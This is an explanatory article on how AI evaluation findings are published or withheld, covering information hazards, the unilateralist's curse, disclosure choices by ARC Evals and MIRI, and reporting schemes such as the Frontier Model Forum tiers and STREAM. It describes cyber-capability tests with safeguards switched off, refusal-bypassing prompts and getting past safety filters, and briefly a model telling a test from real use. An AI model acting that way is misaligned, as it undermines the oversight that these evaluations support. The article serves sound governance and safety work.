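# Publishing and withholding technical findings in AI governance: clearance, confidentiality and information hazards

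## Who produces technical findings for AI governance, and why some are withheld

Technical AI governance is technical work, such as testing, measurement and verification, done to inform or enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Laws, company safety rules and decisions to release a new model all depend partly on its findings. The public often sees only some of these findings, because a detail could help someone do harm, a company owns the information, or a state restricts it.

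Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) give the usual definition of technical AI governance in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They define it as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, meaning the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. They describe three uses for this work. It can identify a problem that needs a rule, as when researchers follow progress in AI video and warn that deepfakes are about to get worse. It can inform a choice between rules, such as whether to make developers register their models or only disclose facts about them. It can also improve the options, since better methods for testing a model from outside would make audits more thorough and safety requirements easier to enforce. Work aimed directly at making an AI system safer is a neighbouring field that overlaps with technical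 AI governance. Reuel and colleagues also warn that some of these aims conflict. For example, giving many people access to an AI system may make it harder to keep that system secure.

### A dangerous-capability test

The hardest findings to publish come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can help someone cause serious harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon.

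The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, built one such test out of a simulated company network. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours for it. In April 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, ten attempts at the task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and did not claim to know how it would do against well-defended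 ones.

That test soon became too easy for newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

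Outside tests can affect which safety rules a company applies to its own models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet this threshold. Anyone judging OpenAI's decision needs to know what AISI's tests found.

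### The four settings

What evaluators can find out depends on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model queries and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access covers the whole system and includes the ability to train the model further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and only briefly. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of these tests involve a non-public model, meaning a model or a version of one that its developer has not released, so testing cannot start without the developer's consent.

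Government institutes have some of the best access to AI models. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose funding is agreed by the Treasury and Parliament, and reports a budget of £66 million a year. According to DSIT (2026), AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. For thorough testing, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for access that no customer gets: a "helpful only" version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). Because AISI is part of a ministry, it answers to ministers, who can withhold its reports.

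Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, when "Super Intelligence" was added to its name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British body receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the centre had made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that the centre had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at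 the Worst Possible Time*.

Contract researchers work for a government but are not part of it. They include security firms, consultancies and research organisations such as RAND, which runs federally funded research centres in the United States. Some test models, and others build the tests. Constantin reports, for example, that AISI made Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The commissioning government pays for the work, and contractors usually see whatever it can pass on to them, which may be a non-public model or only the version on general sale. The sponsor controls publication through the contract, which may require pre-publication review, a check by an employer, sponsor or company that a text must pass before release.

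Nonprofit evaluators depend on developers for early access to models. A prominent example is METR, a California research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and is funded mostly by donations. Commercial firms such as Irregular run similar tests. Nonprofits can test any public model without asking, but they need an invitation for early access, and its terms may give the developer a say over what they publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. A developer that dislikes a report can therefore decline to invite the evaluator again, which puts pressure on evaluators even when no contract restricts what they publish. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not spell out what that means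 in practice.

Government grants, foundations and companies fund university research. AISI has more than £15 million to give to outside projects. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into AISI's Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so a developer's money can reach outside researchers through a government programme. Academics mostly study models that anyone can use or download. This frees them from a developer's terms for early access but gives them less evidence, because a released model's safeguards can hide its capabilities and query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. The model is also already in use by the time they study it. Universities do not normally veto their researchers' papers, and US policy protects what it calls fundamental research, whose results researchers ordinarily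 publish and share, from most controls. That protection weakens when a university accepts a contract that lets the sponsor block publication.

### Three reasons for holding something back

People in all four settings withhold material, and they often call it "sensitive". The word covers at least three different things.

Some content is hazardous because it would help a reader do harm, regardless of who owns it or what any government thinks of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk of harm from spreading true information an information hazard. The evaluators themselves usually decide whether to withhold such content, by judging what readers might do with it.

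Other content belongs to a company. An evaluator with early access may learn how large a model is, how its developer trained it or when it will come out, all of which a competitor would like to know. Companies usually protect this information with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party to reveal specified information. Charnock and colleagues list NDAs among the safeguards that could make companies willing to grant deeper access.

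A state can restrict information formally by classifying it, which legally limits access to people with a security clearance because its release would damage national security. It can also restrict information informally, as when a superior tells someone to stop publishing without giving a reason. The motive may be security, politics or both.

AISI's *Early lessons* separates the first two reasons, listing commercially sensitive information from pre-release access alongside information on how people can misuse AI systems or remove their safeguards. Staff see either kind only if they need it for their work, and AISI uses code names for companies and test exercises. Evaluators also withhold information to protect their tests, a motive that fits none of the three reasons well. A developer that had seen the questions could train a model on them, and later scores would mean little. AISI wants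 guarantees that companies will not log its test sessions, and it is looking for ways to earn trust in its results without revealing its full method.

An imagined finding makes the difference between the three reasons easier to see. Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that in seven tries out of ten it can perform one step of a cyberattack, the move from an ordinary employee's account to an administrator's. The complete report holds:

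- the score, and the conclusion that the model gives attackers real help
- the instructions and software tools that got the model to perform
- the security flaw it used and the code it wrote
- the model's name, its planned release date and the developer's own test results
- a paragraph from an intelligence agency about a hostile group that keeps failing at this very step.

An editor who worried only about hazard would cut the instructions, the description of the flaw and the code, but keep the score, the conclusion and the model's name. The editor could restore the description of the flaw once the software's maker had fixed it. A company's lawyer would cut the model's name, the release date and the internal results, but could keep the code, since the flaw is in somebody else's software. Readers would then know that some model can do this, but not which one. A security official would cut the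 intelligence paragraph and might leave the rest alone. An official with a political motive might remove the conclusion or stop the whole report, although the conclusion is the part least useful to an attacker.

There can be several reasons to withhold the same passage. A method for getting past a model's safety filter, for example, is useful to criminals, reveals how the company built the filter, and embarrasses the company. Charnock and colleagues note that what evaluators learn from deeper access could help adversaries and damage a company's reputation. A reader who sees only that something was left out cannot tell which of these two concerns was the reason, so a company or ministry has an incentive to cite information hazard, the most respectable reason.

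### The forms of a partly published finding

Findings reach readers in several forms, which run roughly from the most open to the least:

- Full paper: the method, results and limits, in enough detail for another team to check the work. AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy next to its shorter blog post.
- Summary: the main results without most of the material behind them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates by level of difficulty. On one set of tests the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the "elite" level.
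- Anonymised results: the scores appear, but a label such as "Model A" hides the model or the company.
- Redacted report: the original document, after someone has removed specific passages.
- Restricted annex: a part of the report that only named or cleared readers receive, while the rest is public.
- Private briefing: the evaluator tells officials or the developer and publishes nothing. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* names policymakers in the UK and US governments, national security partners and AI companies among those with whom it shares findings.
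- Silence: nobody outside learns the result, and perhaps not even that a test took place.

The same finding can take more than one of these forms, for example a public summary and a private briefing on the details. Institutions do not always disclose that they are withholding findings. AISI states in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and that it leaves out its work on "dual-use science", research with both beneficial and harmful applications, so readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. The American pause, by contrast, became public through press reports. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) then released a letter in which the senator raised those reports with two White House officials.

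Outsiders who suspect that a public body is withholding a result can file a freedom-of-information request, a formal legal demand for records the body holds. Freedom-of-information laws usually let the body refuse on grounds such as national security and commercial confidentiality. They generally do not cover the files of private companies or independent nonprofits.

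## Deciding whether a finding is too dangerous to publish

Much of the vocabulary for judging information hazards comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which sorts them into types. Bostrom did not try to measure how common the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of publishing. Four of his types matter most for AI testing. To illustrate them with a harmless example, suppose a school uses an AI tutor that should give hints but never full answers, and evaluators look for ways to get full answers from it.

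- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. For the tutor, it would be the exact wording of a request that produces a full answer.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. If the evaluators mention only that the rule fails when a pupil asks the tutor to mark finished work, pupils can find the wording themselves.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Pupils may have posted fifty supposed tricks online, most of them useless. A report that names the three that work saves everyone else the search.
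- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as a way of organising work. The evaluators might describe how ten people divided up the tricks and logged every attempt, and a group of pupils could then use the same system on next year's tutor.

Deleting the exact wording of the request removes the data hazard but leaves the other three. Withholding can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, points out in a digest on the subject that nobody knows how often this happens, because successful suppressions can't be counted.

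### Weighing attackers against defenders

A reviewer need not worry about findings whose misuse would do little damage. For other findings, the reviewer needs to know who could misuse them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A scientific insight helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Working code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one. AI models that can turn a paper into working code widen the zone because they supply skill that the reader lacks.

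The next question is what the finding adds to what attackers already have. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some attackers, such as state agencies, may also be able to replicate withheld work, but they want reviewers to consider all potential attackers, many of whom have less talent and computing power. They also reject the argument that another group will soon publish the same result anyway, because nobody would hold anything back if every group reasoned this way. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

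Publication also helps defenders, especially when a fix exists and spreads easily, as with software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch closes the hole completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. Security researchers therefore usually warn the software's maker first and publish later. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system by hand in every building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone defend against one.

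Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to change than software. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects AI output helps less than it seems to, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe based their conclusion on argument and examples rather than measurements. They also considered only security, leaving out the other benefits of openness, such as the ability to hold laboratories to account.

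The conclusion also fits some evaluation findings better than others. In the imagined cyberattack test, a patch fixes the security flaw, but the instructions that got the model to perform are harder to judge. The developer can block those instructions on its own servers, but nobody can update copies of a similar model that people have already downloaded. The score gives an attacker little beyond encouragement, and defenders can use it to judge how urgently they need to act.

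The last consideration is reversibility. Nonlinear's digest stresses that reviewers can publish a withheld finding later but cannot make a published one secret again. In a doubtful case, this favours starting with a small audience and widening it. But delay can also do irreversible harm. A ministry that must decide this month whether a model needs stronger safeguards cannot use a finding that comes out next year. Reviewers can often avoid choosing between release and delay by publishing part of the finding, and reporting standards such as STREAM address how much detail to include.

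### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Several people may hold the same finding and judge it separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, work out what happens when any one of them can publish alone. Suppose five evaluators hold a harmful finding and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one of them publishes. For N holders who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of release is

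1 − (1 − p)^N

which rises to 65% for ten holders and 88% for twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. This happens in the model even though all the holders want what is best for everyone and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. A possible historical case is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments are thought to have known until the late 1970s. All four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

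The same arithmetic makes publication less likely when each person has a veto. If five reviewers must all approve a harmless paper and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" an initiative and compare it to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This can happen to a report on an unreleased model if the evaluator's reviewers, the developer's lawyers and a government office can each stop it.

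A veto protects against harmful releases, so choosing a rule means weighing the risk of publishing a harmful finding against the risk of withholding a safe one. The table compares three rules for five people who each have a 10% chance of misjudging a finding, whether it is harmful or safe.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a harmless finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
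| Any one person can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one person can block | 0.001% | 41% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that the five reviewers make their mistakes independently. Colleagues with the same training and the same briefing tend to make the same mistakes. If they always did, every figure in the table would be 10%, so five reviewers would be no better than one.

Majority voting does well in the table, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend it when the holders of a finding can find each other. Often they can't, or they would have to reveal the hazard to discuss it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each holder then imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if a majority would agree. A holder can also require a wider margin of safety when there are more other holders.

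Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his cleared colleagues would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Progressive* also aimed to open a closed policy to public scrutiny. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on this admission to argue that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies put so much pressure on people to conform that a push in the other direction could have helped, even if the curse is real. This reply gives AI evaluators no general rule, but those whose findings already need several approvals have more reason to worry about wrongful blocking than about a rash colleague.

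### What ARC Evals cut in 2023

In 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had to decide whether findings in its first evaluation report were too dangerous to publish. The team had tested how well agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could carry out realistic tasks on their own, including a simulated phishing attack. An agent is a language model inside a program, often called scaffolding, that lets it take a series of actions such as browsing the web. ARC Evals removed the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses.

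The worry that the report would help people build more capable agents had some basis. OpenAI had included a short description of the team's earlier tests in a document published with GPT-4, and the developer of Auto-GPT, a popular early agent program, said that this description had inspired him. In Bostrom's terms the description was an idea hazard, since he had only a summary to work from. ARC Evals thought somebody would probably have built such a program soon anyway, and noted that developers had created LangChain, a similar tool, before ARC Evals' work came out.

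ARC Evals did not think the cuts to its report were likely to reduce risk. Its best guess was that fuller publication would have made the world safer and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. It also guessed that most of the relevant people would have approved, so fuller publication passed the imaginary vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But some people who had reviewed a draft for such risks had serious concerns. Because there was no consensus and little public discussion to draw on, ARC Evals chose caution, which in effect let a minority veto fuller publication.

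The team said it might release the material later, offered safety researchers a way to request access, and planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers. It also published its reasons and disclosed that it leaned toward the opposite choice, so outsiders could dispute the decision. The team made this decision itself, whereas METR's later agreements with developers added questions of company confidentiality.

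Paul Christiano led the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began, and wanted the team to share much more. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) defended publishing test tasks, results, descriptions of what agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He argued that developers who underestimate their models, for example by assuming that a model cannot tell a test from real use, will take too few precautions. He also thought that governments respond more to evidence of dangerous capabilities than investors and researchers do.

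The main downside he considered was faster AI progress, which leaves less time to prepare. He thought this downside was modest because the people pushing hardest for progress already knew what their models could do, so a public report would mostly inform everyone else. He also expected early progress to use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by a day now, slower progress later would give back about half a day, when time would be more valuable. He estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms, but called this a wild guess.

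Christiano took the unilateralist's curse seriously and agreed that small groups should not act against a consensus about risk. But he believed that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing, and he denied that silence was a safe default, since keeping the public ignorant of AI capabilities could lead to catastrophe. His estimate covers the danger of speeding up AI and losing control of it, but not findings that would help a reader make a weapon, where an attacker may lack the very information being published.

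### Organisations that chose secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on keeping very advanced AI safe, had taken the opposite approach five years earlier. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them.

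MIRI argued that it is hard to know where a theoretical insight will lead. Some insights resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. It makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so nobody needs to hide it. Others resemble probability theory, which people developed long before anyone used it to build machine learning. If an insight into AI safety turned out to be like probability theory, publishing it could speed up the development of the systems MIRI feared. Finding out might take years, so MIRI favoured long delays before publication.

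MIRI also reported that its researchers, when they expected to publish, avoided whole areas of thought because an idea there might prove dangerous. They said they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats. The policy let them put off judging whether a result was dangerous until somebody wanted to share it outside. For reasons that had little to do with hazard, MIRI also wanted to save the time spent explaining unfinished ideas, and it doubted that outsiders would get much from them. It acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems.

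Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's nondisclosure policy in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) because it would give the field evidence about the consequences of withholding research. That evidence has been hard to interpret. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's research was still nondisclosed by default then. By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities and promised to explain its research results better, but it did not formally repeal the policy. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the project's failure, but outsiders who never saw the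 work cannot tell whether it was dangerous or whether criticism would have exposed its problems sooner.

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, covers information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Staff must label every project secret, private or public. They may share a secret project only with selected individuals and a private one only with selected groups. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* adds that employees need not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but should admit it and explain why if asked. It is unclear what became of these rules or how well they worked.

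MIRI and Christiano both worried that AI would advance too fast, and part of their disagreement disappears when we consider who already has the information. Publishing a test result mostly gives the public information that developers already have or can easily get, while publishing a new theory may give developers information they lack. MIRI's argument is therefore much stronger for original research into how AI works than for the results of testing an existing model, and an evaluator who cites it needs to show that the withheld material contains a new method.

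### A committee for hazard claims

In all these cases, the people who held the information used their own rules to decide what was hazardous. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a common procedure, partly because an exception for information hazards can become a cover for selective secrecy. A committee would review each proposed restriction and would include at least the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside expert in the relevant field. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its internal safety team, but it would still need a named external reviewer if the study claimed that some method reduces catastrophic risk. For findings used to justify releasing a model or making a policy, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve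 medical research on people.

The committee would have to complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or access for vetted researchers would reduce the risk
- how far the material may circulate, from public release with redactions to delayed release
- a date or condition for looking at the restriction again.

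If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. A public log would then record the level of restriction, the categories of material withheld, the review date and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could challenge a restriction because it is too broad, because the committee was not independent enough, or because the review date has passed. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have to be people who took no part in the original decision.

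This would make some abuses harder. An evaluator could no longer drop a result silently and mention hazard only when somebody asks. Named reviewers would be risking their reputations, and the review date would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by neglect. Still, a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could probably get the restriction approved. The public would see the category of material but not the detailed account of possible misuse, so a challenger would have to dispute an argument without reading it. Navaie also says that the log should explain why material is restricted, but his list of what each entry must contain omits the reason. Because the same scale of restrictions covers hazards and trade secrets, readers of an entry without a reason could not tell which of the two the company had invoked.

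Navaie does not say who appoints the committee's members, and the lead researcher, who may want to avoid a dispute with a sponsor, always has a seat. He also does not give a voting rule. If members make mistakes independently and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a finding, whether harmful or harmless, then requiring all three to sign before a finding stays secret would leave a harmful one unrestricted 27% of the time. Letting any one member insist on secrecy would keep a harmless finding secret equally often. A majority vote would reduce both figures to about 3%.

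Navaie presents the procedure as an untested proposal. So far he has tried only the accompanying scoring scheme, which two people applied to three papers with substantial agreement. He expects a laboratory that adopted all the rules alone to lose time to competitors, so he wants journals, funders and regulators to require them. The procedure would also involve more outside scrutiny than is usual in the field. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim.

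Even a well-run committee would rule only on the restrictions submitted to it. A developer can avoid the procedure by refusing to give an evaluator access, and a government can stop publication without asking a committee. When the procedure applies, its best protection against false hazard claims is the external reviewer, who can read the withheld material and refuse to sign. That protection is weak if the company whose result is under review chooses the reviewer.

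## Reporting dangerous-capability tests without the dangerous details

An evaluator who decides to publish part of a finding has to choose which part. Two schemes give detailed advice on this for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, starts from the danger of disclosing too much. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a report by who should see them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which also covers chemical tests, lists what an outsider needs to know to judge a test.

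Both schemes cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The Forum's tiers also cover red-teaming, in which experts try to get a model to give harmful help, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The table lists every item in the Forum's scheme. The right-hand column holds the items that may change tier because of the test results.

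| Who may read it | Items that normally stay in this tier | Items that can move with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: anyone | research question; scientific domain; outline of the method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; limitations | models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Tier 2: trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | in-depth methods | fully specified threat models; detailed interpretation of results; ways of enhancing the model |
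| Tier 3: those who must act on it, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | training data; private datasets | specific model vulnerabilities |

A threat model describes who might attack, what they would try to do and where AI would help them. The public learns the general research question, but only trusted networks see the full scenario. The Forum would mostly withhold the most severe scenarios even from those networks.

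For a benchmark, the public part of the report includes one example question, with hazardous details such as a virus's name removed. It also gives the model's accuracy, any human participants' scores, and the overall risk level before and after safeguards. Detailed methods are shared only with trusted networks, because a test may contain hazardous knowledge or belong to a company. A model's specific weaknesses are shared with the fewest people, because describing how to exploit a particular model is close to giving instructions for doing so.

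The Forum advises evaluators to withhold the name of the model they tested, which they would normally give, if the test exposed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. However, it favours naming models already released publicly so that outside security experts can help. A weakness can be disclosed more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, evaluators may tell trusted networks that a model is exploitable without revealing which model or how.

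If a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may withhold even the main findings and publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want fuller publication when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. Both recommendations make sense, but together they give the public the least evidence about the most capable models. A reader who learns only that a model is rated "high" risk cannot judge whether the developer should have rated it "critical".

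The scheme also mixes two reasons for secrecy, the risk of misuse and company ownership. The Forum would keep training data private for both reasons, but it would limit the circulation of "bespoke" tests only because of ownership. The Forum calls the tiers preliminary, and they reflect the views of its member companies, which have a commercial interest in where the lines between tiers are drawn.

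### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM, published in August 2025, is a standard for model reports, the documents in which developers describe the safety tests of a new model. Its authors come from organisations including METR, Stanford and GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, and they took advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

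- Threat relevance (3 criteria): what the test measures, which scores would be reassuring or alarming, and an example question with an answer.
- Construction and grading (9): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or an AI model graded the answers.
- Elicitation (3): which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what they did to get its best performance.
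- Performance (3): scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline (5): how human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison.
- Interpretation (5): the conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions for the next few months, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements among them.

For each criterion, a report earns one point for meeting the full standard, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing for less. The criterion on example questions, for instance, has a minimum of one question with a sample answer, and full credit also requires a statement of whether the example is typical. Scorers grade each test separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they can apply once to the whole report. Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28.

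McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. The score measures only reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it completely, and a high score does not mean that the model is safe.

Authors can heavily redact an example question without losing points, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. In the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues provide, placeholders replace the pathogen's name and about 600 words of procedure, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Authors also lose no points for omitting a detail entirely if they confirm that they gave it to an independent body, such as AISI, and include that body's statement about it. Another sample passage mentions 12 scenarios that the developer tested but cannot describe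 because of information hazards. It still gives the developer's conclusion and adds that a panel of government experts confirmed the risk rating.

Such a statement is only as informative as the check it is based on. An institute that has read the testers' prompts can vouch that the testers made a serious effort, but that is a much narrower claim than saying the risk rating is right.

The two schemes disagree most about elicitation. The same model can score very differently depending on its prompts, tools and time to work, so a low score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. STREAM therefore requires a public list of the methods. The Forum puts these details in Tier 2, though it acknowledges that many of the experts it consulted wanted them public. It suggests publishing something more general, such as how many hours the testers spent.

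### One invented test under both schemes

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 multiple-choice questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments. A model answers 62% correctly, while biologists with doctorates average 40%. The evaluator got the model's score by using a prompt that stops it from refusing.

| Part of the finding | Forum's tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, multiple choice | public | public |
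| Scores of 62% and 40% | public, unless the result is too alarming | public, with margins of error and details of the experts |
| One example question | public, with hazardous words removed | public, with redactions and a note on how typical it is |
| The attack the evaluator has in mind | full version for trusted networks | public summary of the type of attacker, the route and the AI capability |
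| The prompt that stops refusals | kept private until the developer has fixed the problem | may stay secret if an independent body has seen it |
| The other 199 questions and the answer key | private | not required |

Twenty of STREAM's criteria apply to this test. Six others don't apply because multiple-choice answers need no graders, and two don't apply because they are for tests without a human baseline, and the expert scores are a baseline here. Suppose the evaluator's report fully meets 16 of the 20. It earns half a point for giving the experts' number and qualifications but not how the evaluator recruited them, and another half for giving a margin of error but not the number of runs. It earns nothing on the other two criteria, because it contains no predictions and omits how long staff had to consider the results. The total is 17 points out of 20.

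A reader of this report can work out that the model's score on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so its lead over the experts is unlikely to be luck if enough experts took the test. The reader can also ask whether those experts worked in the right field, whether the multiple-choice format made the test too easy, and whether the evaluator chose its danger threshold before seeing the score.

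Three other checks are impossible without the questions.

- Item quality: one example cannot show whether the rest are sound. If the answer key is wrong on 20 questions and the model gave the right answer to all of them, its true score is 72%.
- Contamination: the model may have met some questions during training. If it had memorised the answers to 40 of them, it solved only 84 of the remaining 160, or 52.5%.
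- Replication: another team could write 200 similar questions and get a score of 50%. Nobody could then tell whether the difference came from the questions, the prompts or the model.

The model beats the experts in all of these cases, so the errors would not change a decision that depends only on that comparison. A rule that required stronger safeguards at 60% would be more sensitive to the errors, because contamination alone could raise the model's score to that threshold.

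### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

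All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they admit that others might grade some items differently. Before settling the scores, they invited the companies to object. They had picked reports with more detail than most. All of these reports came out before STREAM existed, so the scores cannot show whether the standard has changed how companies report.

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The missing examples are hard to excuse because in March 2025, before any of the reports appeared, the Forum to which all three companies belong had recommended publishing one redacted question. The Claude report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, and without an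 example readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or complicated plans.

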